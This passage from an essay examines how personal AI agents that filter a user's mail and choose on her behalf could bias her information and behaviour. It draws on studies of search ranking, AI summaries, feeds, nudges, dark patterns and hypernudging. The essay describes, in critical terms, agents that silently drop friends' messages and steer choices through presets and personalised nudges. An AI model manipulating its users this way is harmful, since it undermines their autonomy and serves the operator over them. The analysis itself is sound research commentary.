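Ruth's tastes have not changed. In week nine she would still open 60% of her friends' messages, but the agent shows her fewer than one a day. The ratio of work messages to friends' messages grows by a third each week, because she opens a larger share of the work messages and the agent then shows her more of them.

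This rule is invented, and a designer could easily avoid the problem. If the agent divided the places according to the share of each kind of message that Ruth opens, instead of the number, the division would settle at 5.7 for work and 4.3 for friends. The agent could also keep a place or two for messages it would otherwise drop, which would give it some evidence of its mistakes. So learning does not have to narrow a selection, but Ruth cannot tell which rule her agent follows.

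### One-sided search results

The best-known evidence that selecting information can change opinions comes from five randomised experiments reported in 2015 by the American psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson. They tested 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India, according to Discover's *Study shows that internet search engines have the power to swing elections*. Communications of the ACM describes the first three experiments, each with 102 people from San Diego. Participants read short biographies of two candidates in an Australian election and said which one they preferred, then used a mock search engine and stated their preference again. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, but some saw the pages favouring one candidate first, and others saw those favouring the opponent first. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift the preferences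 of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by as much as 80% in some groups.

Google's chief executive told Congress that the company had investigated these findings and found the methodology flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019). In *Watching the watchers*, Katharina Zweig objected more specifically to how Epstein and Robertson had measured the effect. In the first experiment, the number of people who preferred candidate A rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose search results favoured her. In the group whose results favoured candidate B, the number who preferred him rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two groups together and got a rise from 31 to 46, or 48%. But a real search engine could favour only one of the candidates, and in this experiment nearly all of the increase was in support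 for A.

Zweig considered the Indian experiment the most realistic, because its participants were about to vote in a real election and knew the candidates. By her calculation, the rankings there swayed between 2% and 4% of all voters, depending on the candidate. The 80% figure came from searching many subgroups for the largest effect, which can produce a large number by chance. Zweig still accepted that the rankings had an effect, and that 2% could decide a close election. The Daily Beast's *Could Google rig the 2016 election?*, also sceptical, conceded that all 60 comparisons in the experiments went in the predicted direction.

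Later experiments found shifts of similar size in people with little prior opinion. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on subjects such as fracking and artificial intelligence, and included only people who said they had no strong beliefs on them. On artificial intelligence, the number who chose the view the results favoured rose by 25%, from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw biased results (50% to 63%).

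### Leaving things out and putting them last

Epstein's experiments left nothing out of the results, but they spread 30 results over five pages, so someone who read only the first page saw mostly one side. People may therefore have been swayed by what they read rather than by the order itself. To separate the two explanations, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, gave 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results on a debated question, such as whether zoos should exist. Five results supported each side. Some people saw the two sides mixed together, while others saw all five results for one side first.

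Many participants changed their minds after searching, but the amount of change did not differ significantly between the orderings. The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect, but the study could have missed a small one. In a further analysis, the researchers found that participants tended to move towards the side whose pages they had mostly opened. The extreme orderings also affected which pages people opened. When supporting pages came first, they made up 74% of the pages participants opened, compared with 32% when they came last.

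These last results are tentative because they came from analyses that Draws and colleagues had not planned in advance. If they hold up, order matters mainly because people don't read to the end, so putting a page last has a weaker version of the effect of leaving it out. An agent that shows Ruth ten of her 120 messages leaves out the other 110. She can scroll down a page of search results, but she can't reach those messages by scrolling through her morning text.

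### Single answers and AI summaries

An agent often gives its user one answer instead of a list. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied this with boxes above search results and with a spoken assistant. In one experiment the search results were balanced, but some participants also saw a box declaring one candidate the better choice. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 38.6%, although participants' ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not shift significantly in that candidate's favour. Participants may simply have followed the recommendation because they had almost no other basis for choosing.

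For the spoken version, 1,138 Americans asked an imitation of Amazon's Alexa about two Australian politicians. One biased answer raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, and six raised it by 65.8%. If half of the participants had supported him beforehand, his support would have risen to about 72% after one answer and 83% after six. When one of the six answers favoured his opponent, the rise was still 50%, and the researchers report that almost no participants noticed the bias when it was disguised this way.

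The conditions made participants very easy to influence. They rated their familiarity with the candidates at barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and they had no stake in the election. The answers for the two candidates were also nearly identical except for the names, so some people heard that one man wanted closer ties with the United States, and others heard the same about his opponent. Changing one's mind on hearing a relevant fact is ordinary learning, so the problem was the false or selectively presented facts more than the participants' willingness to use them.

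*Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, an independent study, tested the boxes that Google places above its search results and found a similar but smaller effect. Its 182 participants had no strong views on the debated questions they searched for, and they too tended to change their attitudes after reading a box.

The newest and largest of these experiments used AI-written summaries. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about debated health issues. Some pages had no summary, and others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation, which puts a typical reader of a summary closer to its position than roughly 60% of the people who saw none. Summaries that stressed harms also changed what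 people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those that stressed benefits had no clear effect on either. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top changed attitudes only slightly.

Xu and colleagues also found that many of these effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. People who give an agent access to their inbox presumably trust AI more than average, so the agent's summaries may influence them more than they would influence a typical participant.

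### Social media feeds

Search experiments usually last minutes, but a social media feed filters what the same person sees for months, as an agent would. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the platforms' algorithms to feeds that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less abuse and more posts from moderate friends. Yet after three months, their political polarization and knowledge had not changed significantly.

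Related experiments also found little effect. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) found that seeing posts from like-minded sources did not make users more polarized. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview with Guess, adds that removing reshared posts did not change political attitudes either.

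All three experiments changed the feeds of people who had already been using them, perhaps for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suspected that this hid an effect, so in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* they tested the effects of both starting and stopping use of an algorithm. For seven weeks in 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved people's opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

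The asymmetry probably has to do with whom people followed. The algorithm showed its new users posts by conservative activists, and some began to follow them. By the end of the experiment, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would still see these accounts. This resembles the loop in Ruth's inbox, except that people confirmed the algorithm's choices themselves by clicking "follow". Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may have differed from everyone else in ways the researchers could not measure.

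In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in X's feed, which changed how people felt about the opposing party. This result is compatible with the null results on Facebook, because deliberately rearranging a feed can have effects that its usual settings don't.

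### What carries over to a private agent

None of these experiments involved an agent that reads private mail, and some of their findings transfer better than others. Ruth's search for an internet provider is much like the search experiments. She knows little about the market, has no strong preference and sees only two offers, so the agent's selection could easily determine which provider she chooses. But she will pay the bill, which gives her more reason to check the selection than volunteers had to check search results about an Australian election. The Indian election and feed experiments suggest that a filter would influence her much less on subjects where she already has firm views, such as which party to vote for.

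The result on political knowledge from Facebook and Instagram offers little reassurance about private messages, because people who miss a story in their feed can hear it on television or from a colleague and may end up knowing just as much. Ruth had no other way to learn about her dinner invitations. An experiment on agents would need to test whether users know what is in their own mail, for example by asking them at the end of a week who wrote to them and what each person wanted.

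Such an experiment would be harder to run than one on a feed. X let its users switch between two feeds, and hundreds of participants agreed to install software that recorded the first 100 posts in each. A researcher studying Muse or Dots would need access to people's correspondence, and each user's messages would be different. Independent researchers may therefore take longer to detect bias in an agent than in a feed.

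### Somebody always filters

Defenders of agents reply that nobody has ever had unfiltered information. Editors choose the news, and secretaries decide which letters reach the boss. The feed experiments partly support this. A chronological feed is also a filter, because it favours whoever posted last, and whether an algorithmic feed is better depends on the algorithm. When Guess and colleagues replaced Facebook's algorithmic feed with a chronological one, people saw more content from untrustworthy sources. But on X, posts by news organisations were 58% rarer in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

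The reply shows that Ruth needs a filter, but not that every filter is acceptable. Readers of a newspaper all get the same front page, so a rival paper or an annoyed reader can point out what it left out. Only Ruth receives her morning text, so no other reader can point out what it omits. Unlike a newspaper, her agent also sorts her mail and chooses apartments and internet offers for her, so a single mistaken note in its memory can affect all of these at once.

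But an agent, unlike a newspaper, can also take instructions. Ruth could ask for arguments on both sides of a question, or for a paper she never reads. Some evidence suggests this would help. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found that biased search rankings for the 2015 British election raised support for the favoured candidate by 39%. A warning that the results were biased reduced the rise to 22.1%, and labels showing which side each result favoured reduced it further, to 13.8%. Only alternating the two sides removed the effect completely. An agent could alternate them on request, and it could read far more sources than Ruth before choosing what to show her.

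Instructions have limits, however, because Ruth would have to rely on the agent to judge which pages favour whom. The researchers already knew this when they showed participants alternating results, which the participants had not asked for. Noticing a bias may not protect her either. In the 2017 experiments, people who noticed the bias without a warning moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not notice it. Epstein attributes this to people's faith in computers, though attentive readers might also be more likely both to spot a bias and to absorb the arguments.

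Ruth can also give instructions only about things that occur to her. She might well ask for both sides of the argument over fracking. But when she told her agent in October that she wanted to spend less, she probably wouldn't have thought to add that she still wanted to hear from her friends.

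## How strongly do digital nudges change what people do?

An agent can show Ruth every option and still influence what she does, because it has to put one option first, decide what happens if she doesn't answer, and pick a moment to ask. The third step of the critics' argument depends on how much such digital nudges change people's behavior. Researchers who pooled the same few hundred experiments have estimated the average effect of a nudge as anywhere from substantial to zero. They disagree less about particular kinds of nudge. Presets and obstacles can change what many people do, while reminders and comparisons with others usually affect few.

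### Five digital nudges

A preset, or default, is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. It saves them the effort of choosing, and many people read it as a recommendation. Once they think of the preset option as theirs, giving it up can also feel like a loss. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) cites a comparison of European countries in which organ donor registration was nearly 60 percentage points higher where people were registered by law unless they objected. Countries differ in other ways too, so the preset may not explain the whole gap.

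A ranking works through attention, since people often stop before the end of a list, as they did in the search experiments.

A reminder brings an intention back to mind when the person can act on it. It helps someone who meant to pay a bill and forgot, but not someone who can't afford to pay.

A social comparison tells people what others do, which suggests what is normal and puts some pressure on those who differ. Mertens and colleagues also describe a trial with more than 600,000 American households, in which regular letters compared each household's energy use with that of similar neighbours. Consumption fell by an average of 2%, about as much as it would have after a short-term price rise of 11% to 20%.

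Friction means extra steps between wanting something and getting it. Each step gives people a chance to reconsider or give up. Having to confirm a $300 purchase may protect Ruth, but companies can also use friction in dark patterns to keep her paying. An agent can remove friction, for example by writing the refund request for the television so that Ruth only has to approve it.

### The average of 447 effects

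To estimate how well nudges work in general, Mertens and colleagues carried out a meta-analysis, pooling the results of more than 200 studies with over two million participants. They expressed each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another, so that they could compare outcomes as different as calories and savings. The average effect was 0.45. According to erikgahner.dk's *How effective is nudging? #3*, they then corrected about 50 of the effects and removed a few that came from a retracted study. That left 447 effects with an average of 0.43. If half of a group would choose an option without a nudge, an effect of this size would raise the share to about two thirds.

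In July 2022, the journal that had published the meta-analysis printed three letters criticizing it. In one, *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, Bakdash and Marusich (2022) pointed out that small positive effects were common, but the negative results that should have occurred by chance were largely missing. Bakdash and Marusich suspected publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results more often than dull ones.

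### How publication bias inflates an average

Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who pay a bill on time from 50% to 52%. A hundred research teams each test it on 200 people, half of whom get the reminder. In groups this small, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about seven points in either direction, so a team needs a difference of about 14 points to call its result statistically significant, meaning unlikely to be a fluke.

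Around five of the 100 teams will, by luck, get a statistically significant positive result, and those results will average about 17 points. The other 95 will average just over one point. If journals publish all five lucky results and one in ten of the rest, readers will find 14 or 15 studies with an average effect of more than six points. That is over three times the true effect of two points, even though every team reported its own result honestly. Larger trials would reduce the problem. With 10,000 people in each group, about four teams in five would detect the two-point effect, so fewer results would go unpublished.

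Statisticians look for signs that studies are missing. Small studies may report larger effects than big ones, or far more results may fall just above the threshold for significance than just below it. Statisticians use these patterns to estimate what the average effect would be if the missing studies were included.

Mertens and colleagues had found signs of bias themselves. Correcting for it lowered their average to 0.31 if they assumed the bias was moderate and to 0.08 if they assumed it was severe. They thought the data only partly supported the assumption of severe bias, and drew their main conclusions from the uncorrected average. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three different corrections to the same data and got averages of -0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

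Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many models of how publication bias might work and gave most weight to those that best predicted the data. Their corrected average effect size was 0.04. When they used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that the true average was above zero.

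### Trials that nobody could leave in a drawer

DellaVigna and Linos (2022) avoided much of this guesswork in *RCTs to Scale* by using a complete set of trials. Two "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services, gave them the results of every trial the units had run in the United States since 2015. One unit worked with federal agencies and the other mostly with cities. A typical trial compared an ordinary letter or email with one that was simpler, more personal or more urgent, and counted how many people then got a vaccine or re-enrolled in a savings plan. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with similar ones from academic journals.

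| | Academic journals | Government nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Participants | 505,337 | Over 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Average share who acted without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase with the nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

They estimated that a trial without a significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as a trial with one. Correcting for this lowered the academic average from 8.7 to 3.9 points and closed 60% to 70% of the gap. Most of the rest came from differences between the nudges. For example, academics had more often met participants in person or changed the design of the choice. According to *Meaningless Means #2* (2022), a post on the research blog Data Colada, removing just one invalid paper cut the academic average from 8.7 to 6.4 points.

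Academic researchers whom DellaVigna and Linos surveyed predicted that the nudge units would achieve 4.0 percentage points, nearly three times the actual figure. Practitioners predicted 1.95, which was closer but still too high.

DellaVigna and Linos don't regard 1.4 points as a failure, because rewording an email costs almost nothing. They also think it probably understates what behavioural science can do. The units could rarely change a preset because of institutional constraints, and the comparison left out the one trial that did. An organisation can also test several nudges and adopt only the best. Operators of personal agents can test on very large groups, as the units did, and have far more freedom to change presets.

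### What each side concedes

Mertens and colleagues accepted in their reply that publication bias affects the literature. In a *Rejoinder* on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues conceded that they had not shown that every nudge fails, and wrote that they would therefore now title their letter "No Overall Evidence". They had found the evidence about the overall average inconclusive, which is a weaker result than evidence that the average is zero. But they maintained that correcting for publication bias should greatly lower confidence in nudges, because by their estimate only 21.5% of the effects exceed 0.3.

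Everyone in the dispute agrees that effects vary widely. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, compare nudging to a sleeping pill that adds eight minutes of sleep a night on average, but could add 108 minutes or take away 92. They conclude that nobody can yet reliably predict a new nudge's effect. The average effect was 0.23 in studies whose designers had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to hide or manipulate a result.

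Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write Data Colada, argue that this variety makes any average useless. In *Meaningless Means #1* (2022), they looked up the largest food effect in the meta-analysis, an enormous 3.08. It came from a study in which a cafeteria served some customers 50% more pasta, and those customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, whose laboratory ran the study, told Simmons and his colleagues that it had not involved a nudge.

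Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges the corrections more directly, by questioning their assumption that the true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the corrections imply that many failures went unpublished. But the same data would also fit a lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do very little, a few do a lot, and hardly any backfire. When Replication Index analysed the positive results without assuming a bell curve, it estimated an average effect of 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.14 to 0.60.

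This average leaves out the nudges that backfire. A government choosing one nudge in advance has to allow for the chance that it will backfire, but an operator can try many and drop the failures. The positive results may therefore be the better guide to what an agent could achieve.

Newer syntheses have not settled how strongly nudges change behavior. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports on a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses with about 30 million participants. The average effect of 0.27 barely changed under one correction but fell to 0.004 under another. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, by Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, pooled 838 effects from 269 meta-analyses of nudges, financial incentives and training. The average effect was 0.173 before correction and 0.063 after, according to RePEc's *New Economics Papers on Nudge and Boosting* (2025). In May 2026, Hardaker,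 Asanov and colleagues adjusted for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

Studies of digital nudges have mostly tested the kinds that agents rely on least. *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, a meta-analysis of what people reveal online, covered 84 nudges in 54 papers. Only four were presets and three changed the order of options. Most of the others were cues, warnings, messages and notices.

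### Why presets hold up better

Maier and colleagues also corrected the average for each broad kind of nudge. The examples from Ruth's day are added here.

| Kind of nudge | Example from Ruth's day | Before correction | After correction | Using only the most precise estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging or presetting options | One internet offer appears above the other | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
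| Giving information | A text says that her bill has gone up | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Helping people act on intentions | A prompt tells her it is time for her run | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The estimate of 0.12 is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.00 to 0.43. It also combines presets with other changes to how a choice is structured. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019), by Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues, examined presets alone and found an average effect of 0.68 across 58 studies. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* found 0.58 from 14 effects. It also found 0.67 for making an option less convenient, but that estimate is based on only five effects and has a plausible range of 0.14 to 1.19.

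Szaszi, Higney and colleagues are sceptical about nudges, but they name presets as one of the few from which they would expect large and consistent effects. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, who are also sceptics, suggest that publication bias may even work in reverse for presets, since researchers may not bother to test one when everyone can guess the result. Large effects are plausible because presets, unlike reminders, work on people who ignore them.

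That advantage disappears if the preset still leaves the person something to do. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues report that 17% of studies of presets found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. In one of the failures, clinics mailed some people a ready-made colonoscopy appointment, which they still had to attend, and asked others to book their own. Attendance was 22% lower among those who received the ready-made appointment.

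DellaVigna and Linos count a nudge as a change of default only if it determines what happens when someone does nothing. The run in Ruth's calendar doesn't meet this test, because she still has to go running. The internet contract that her agent will renew unless she objects meets it, as did the meeting it moved to Friday. The more tasks an agent can complete alone, the more of its suggestions it can turn into defaults in this sense.

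### What dark patterns can do

Governments and academics mostly nudge people towards things like getting vaccinated and saving money. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (2021), Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz instead tested designs that serve only the seller. After nearly 2,000 Americans had answered questions about privacy, the researchers told them they would be enrolled in a data protection plan that was free at first and then charged a monthly fee. Participants learned only afterwards that the plan was fictitious.

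One group could simply accept or decline, and 11.3% accepted. A second group saw mild dark patterns. The accept button was labeled "recommended", and people who wanted to refuse had to go through more screens and choose a sentence saying they didn't want to protect their data. In this group, 25.8% accepted. A third group saw aggressive dark patterns, including several pages about identity theft that they could not skip quickly and a confusingly worded final question, and 41.9% accepted.

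Raising the price made no noticeable difference to acceptance. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version than people with more. The aggressive version made participants angry, and more of them abandoned the survey, but the mild version provoked no comparable backlash. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the techniques separately and found that hiding information, asking trick questions and making it hard to refuse worked particularly well.

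The mild version raised acceptance by 14.5 percentage points, about ten times the average effect for the nudge units. Some of this gap is due to the setting. Accepting took one click in a survey, whereas getting a vaccine takes an afternoon, and participants never held the contract long enough to cancel it. Still, they believed they were making a real purchase. The experiment shows that ordinary interface tricks can get people to accept something that nearly nine in ten would otherwise refuse.

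### Hypernudges

Within each of Luguri and Strahilevitz's groups, everyone saw the same screens. An agent could show each user different screens and change them every day. Karen Yeung described this possibility, which she called hypernudging, in *"Hypernudge": Big Data as a Mode of Regulation by Design* (2017), and Danaher took up her idea. A hypernudge uses data about each person to continuously rearrange the options they see.

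Yeung identified three feedback loops. In the first, software adjusts a person's options in response to what that person does, as when an agent learns from Ruth's behaviour to text her late at night. In the second, the software sends the data back to the company, which can store it and use it for other purposes. In the third, the software adjusts the person's options in response to patterns across the whole population. If a million other users respond better to a single offer than to a pair, Ruth might start getting single offers too.

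This makes a low average less reassuring for defenders of agents. Suppose nudges vary as widely as Maier and colleagues estimated after their correction, around an average of 0.04. If an operator drew ten at random and could tell which worked best, that one would have an effect of about 0.5. This calculation favors the operator because it assumes that the operator always identifies the best nudge and that the effects of an agent's messages vary as much as those measured on pasta and pensions. But it shows how constant testing could help an operator find a strong nudge among mostly weak ones.

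Learning what works on one particular person is much slower. Suppose Ruth accepts half of her agent's proposals, and better timing would raise this to 60%. To detect the difference reliably, the agent would need to make about 800 proposals, half at the usual time and half at the better one. At ten a day, this would take about eleven weeks, during which her habits might change. An operator that pooled data from a million users could collect that many responses in minutes, but it would learn what works on average or on people like Ruth.

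Direct tests of personalised nudges have found moderate to large gains. In *Nudge Me Right* (2020), Eyal Peer and colleagues measured how people make decisions and used the results to choose which of several messages to show each person to encourage a stronger password. Matching the message to the person made it up to four times as effective as giving everyone the same one. That figure is the best case, and it comes from a decision that takes seconds.

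*Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, by Susan Athey, Niall Keleher and Jann Spiess, found a smaller gain in a field experiment on more than 53,000 American college students. It tested messages that encouraged students to renew their financial aid early. In one year, nudging everybody raised early renewal by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%. The researchers estimated that nudging only a carefully chosen half of the students would have kept about 75% of this benefit, making each message one and a half times as effective on average. But the intuitive approach of choosing the students least likely to renew worked less well than picking at random. Even with detailed information about a user, an agent's predictions about what will influence her may therefore be wrong.

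Both experiments personalised a nudge once. Predrag Klasnja and colleagues came closer to Yeung's continuous version with HeartSteps, an app that sent 44 adults suggestions for physical activity suited to the time of day, the weather and their location. Several times a day for six weeks, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or did not. The researchers reported in 2019 that suggestions initially raised the number of steps in the following half hour by about two thirds, but the effect shrank and averaged 14% over the whole study. The app did not learn which suggestions worked on each user, so the effect of a true hypernudge might fade more slowly.

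### Many small defaults a day

If Ruth's agent nudged her 20 times a day, she would receive 7,300 nudges a year. If each nudge had the average effect found by the nudge units, about 100 of her choices would turn out differently. If each worked as well as the mild dark patterns, more than 1,000 would. A hundred changes might make little difference to her life if they were scattered among restaurants, meeting times and news stories, but she would notice the expense if they were all extra purchases from one shop.

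Multiplying the effect of one nudge by the number of nudges may exaggerate their total effect, because choices affect one another. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) finds that nudges have less effect when people had little motivation to begin with, and when researchers also count what people give up in exchange. For example, if an agent persuades Ruth to take the stairs at work and she then skips her evening run, a study that measures only stair use would overstate how much the nudge increased her exercise.

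Multiplication could also understate the total effect, because one preset can determine many later choices. If Ruth lets her agent order groceries from a particular shop, next week's order will probably go there too, and her purchase history will make that shop look like her preference. The accounts that people followed because of X's algorithm had a similar lasting effect.

Some effects fade once the nudging stops. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that the savings from home energy letters shrink by 10% to 20% a year after the last letter, so between half and three quarters would remain after three years. *Choice architecture interventions to change physical activity and sedentary behavior* found that the effect of signs encouraging people to use the stairs seems to weaken once the signs are removed. These results matter less for an agent, because there is no reason for it to stop nudging. HeartSteps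 is a better comparison, because its effect faded while the suggestions continued. Presets are less likely to lose their effect, since they work even if Ruth doesn't notice them.

People may also resist. Anger at the aggressive dark patterns suggests that an agent that pushes too hard would lose users, but the calmer response to the mild ones suggests that gentler steering could continue for a long time. Telling people about a nudge may not make them resist it, since *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports one set of experiments in which nudges worked equally well whether or not the researchers disclosed them. Their effect depended instead on whether people already wanted the option. That would limit how far an agent could push Ruth towards things she dislikes, but leave her open to influence wherever she is undecided.

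All these studies measured one nudge, or one series of similar nudges, on one kind of behaviour. An agent sets presets for a person's money, time and friendships at once, and can use what it learns about one to adjust the others. Measuring the combined effect would take a trial in which some users' agents had presets that favoured, say, spending and going out, while other users' agents had no presets and asked every time. After six months, researchers could compare the two groups' bank balances and calendars, then switch off the presets and see which differences lasted. They would also have to ask the users which differences they had wanted, because the data would not show whether a preset had saved a user time by making a choice she would have made anyway or had made one she would have refused.

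## Does being nudged make people less autonomous?

Suppose Ruth's internet contract renews because she never answered her agent's text about it. She may feel that she chose the contract, since nobody pressed her. But she could easily have refused it only if she saw the text and refusing took little work. The contract fits her values only if she would approve of it after comparing it with the alternatives. One of these three things can be true without the others, as may have been the case with her missing dinner invitations. Experiments on nudges have mostly measured the first, whether people feel that they chose.

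### How free nudged people feel

In *And How Would That Make You Feel?* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2020), participants read about choices and predicted how autonomous they would feel. They expected to feel less autonomous if someone had already selected an option for them, but not if they only learned what most other people chose.

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) tested these predictions in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* by asking people taking a five-minute online survey to do a version twice as long for no extra pay. In an experiment with 454 people, 45% agreed when neither answer was preselected, and 61% agreed when the longer version was. Felt autonomy averaged 3.8 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the groups.

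A further experiment, with 1,322 people, compared imagining this choice with making it. People who imagined the preset and read an explanation of how it worked expected slightly less autonomy than people who imagined a blank form (3.69 against 3.90). Those who actually faced the preset reported no loss, with or without the explanation. But this time the preset changed few choices, so it couldn't do much damage to anyone's autonomy. It raised agreement from 43.4% to 49.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people who remembered the preset, agreement rose to 62% and felt autonomy still did not fall, but that comparison is less reliable because these people may differ from the rest.

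Michaelsen and two colleagues provided a stronger test in three experiments with 2,083 people, part of Michaelsen's thesis, *Experiences and Perceptions of Default Nudges*. In two of them, participants furnished an imaginary apartment and could pay a little more rent for greener versions of ten appliances. In the larger of the two, people chose 7.5 green appliances on average when the green versions were preset, 4.1 when the standard versions were preset, and 4.7 when nothing was preset. In the third experiment, 1,187 participants could keep a real bonus of 20 cents or give it to hurricane relief.

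| Preset | Share who donated | Felt autonomy (out of 9) | Perceived threat to freedom (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bonus | 25.9% | 7.90 | 2.54 |
| None | 35.5% | 7.92 | 2.55 |
| Donate the bonus | 44.4% | 7.92 | 2.95 |

Changing the preset moved the share of donors by 18.5 percentage points, but it moved how autonomous people felt by only 0.02 points. When the researchers pooled all three experiments, they could rule out that a preset lowered felt autonomy by more than about a tenth of a standard deviation, a very small amount, compared with no preset. People did notice that the form was trying to influence them, since those with the donation preset saw a slightly greater threat to their freedom, but they objected to the form no more than the others did.

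Arvanitis and colleagues (2020), however, found some evidence that nudges reduce autonomy. When people chose among three imaginary health insurance plans, a preset lowered one of three measures of autonomy. The effect disappeared with nine plans. The experiment had only 139 participants, so it is much weaker evidence than the other three.

### When people know about the nudge

The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote in 2009 that presets "typically work best in the dark". If he is right, telling people about a preset should stop it from working. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with hypothetical advance directives, documents in which people state what medical treatment they want if they become too ill to say. More than 750 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and New York Times readers completed a form covering five treatments, such as dialysis and a mechanical ventilator.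 Some forms were preset to accept the treatments to prolong life, and others to decline them for the sake of comfort.

Without a warning, people chose comfort 46.9% of the time when it was the preset and 30.2% of the time when it wasn't, a gap of about 17 points. The gap was about 10 points among participants who first read a warning that explained presets and mentioned that some people would get the opposite one. The warning seems to have weakened the preset's effect without removing it.

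Researchers in Rotterdam and Hamburg later ran a laboratory experiment with higher stakes. They gave 498 students €10 each and asked how much they would contribute to a climate fund. Students who saw an empty box gave €1.82 on average. Those who saw a preset of €8 gave €2.95, even though only about one in nine students who saw the preset accepted it unchanged. Telling students that the preset might influence their decision made no significant difference (€3.04), and neither did telling them it was meant to encourage higher contributions (€2.92). Students who generally disliked being told what to do reacted to the warning much like everyone else.

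Warnings may fail partly because people don't take them in. In the hurricane experiment, half of the participants read that the preset might affect their choice and in which direction, but 47% of that half failed a question about what they had read. Among those who passed, the gap between the two presets was only about seven points, mainly because people whose preset was to keep the money gave more often. Those who passed may have been unusually careful, but the result suggests that warnings could work better if people absorbed them. People would probably pay less attention to warnings that an agent attached to each of 20 suggestions a day than to a single warning from a researcher.

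People may also follow a preset because they take it as advice. *Nudgeability*, a review of when people are open to nudges, describes experiments in which participants chose university courses in an imaginary scenario. The preset worked better when they knew that the university administration had selected it. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) found in *Transparent by choice* that volunteering information about a digital preset made people more likely to go along with it.

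A third possibility is that people want to correct for a preset but don't know how. Ruth may know that her agent's preset makes her more likely to renew, but not whether she would have renewed without it.

These explanations have different implications for autonomy. If Ruth knowingly follows good advice, the preset has helped her do what she wanted. If she knows about the influence but can't undo it, the operator has been honest with her but hasn't restored her control. Experiments that measure only whether the preset still works can't distinguish these cases. *Nudgeability* adds that most research on disclosure concerns presets, so there is less evidence on whether a warning would weaken the influence of a ranking or a well-timed text.

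### What people will pay to decide for themselves

Participants give up nothing when they rate how autonomous they feel, so economists have looked for firmer evidence by measuring what people will give up to keep the right to make a decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) found that a large majority of participants valued this right beyond any practical benefit it brought them.

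*The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) tested whether people would let an algorithm choose for them. Its 50 participants repeatedly chose between two shapes, one of which won £10. The winner was random, so guessing was worth £5 on average. Participants could instead pay the algorithm to choose, knowing its fee and success rate. Delegating was the more profitable option half of the time, but they did it only 29% of the time. They kept the decision in almost half of the cases where delegating would have earned them more, and delegated in only 5% of the cases where choosing for themselves was better.

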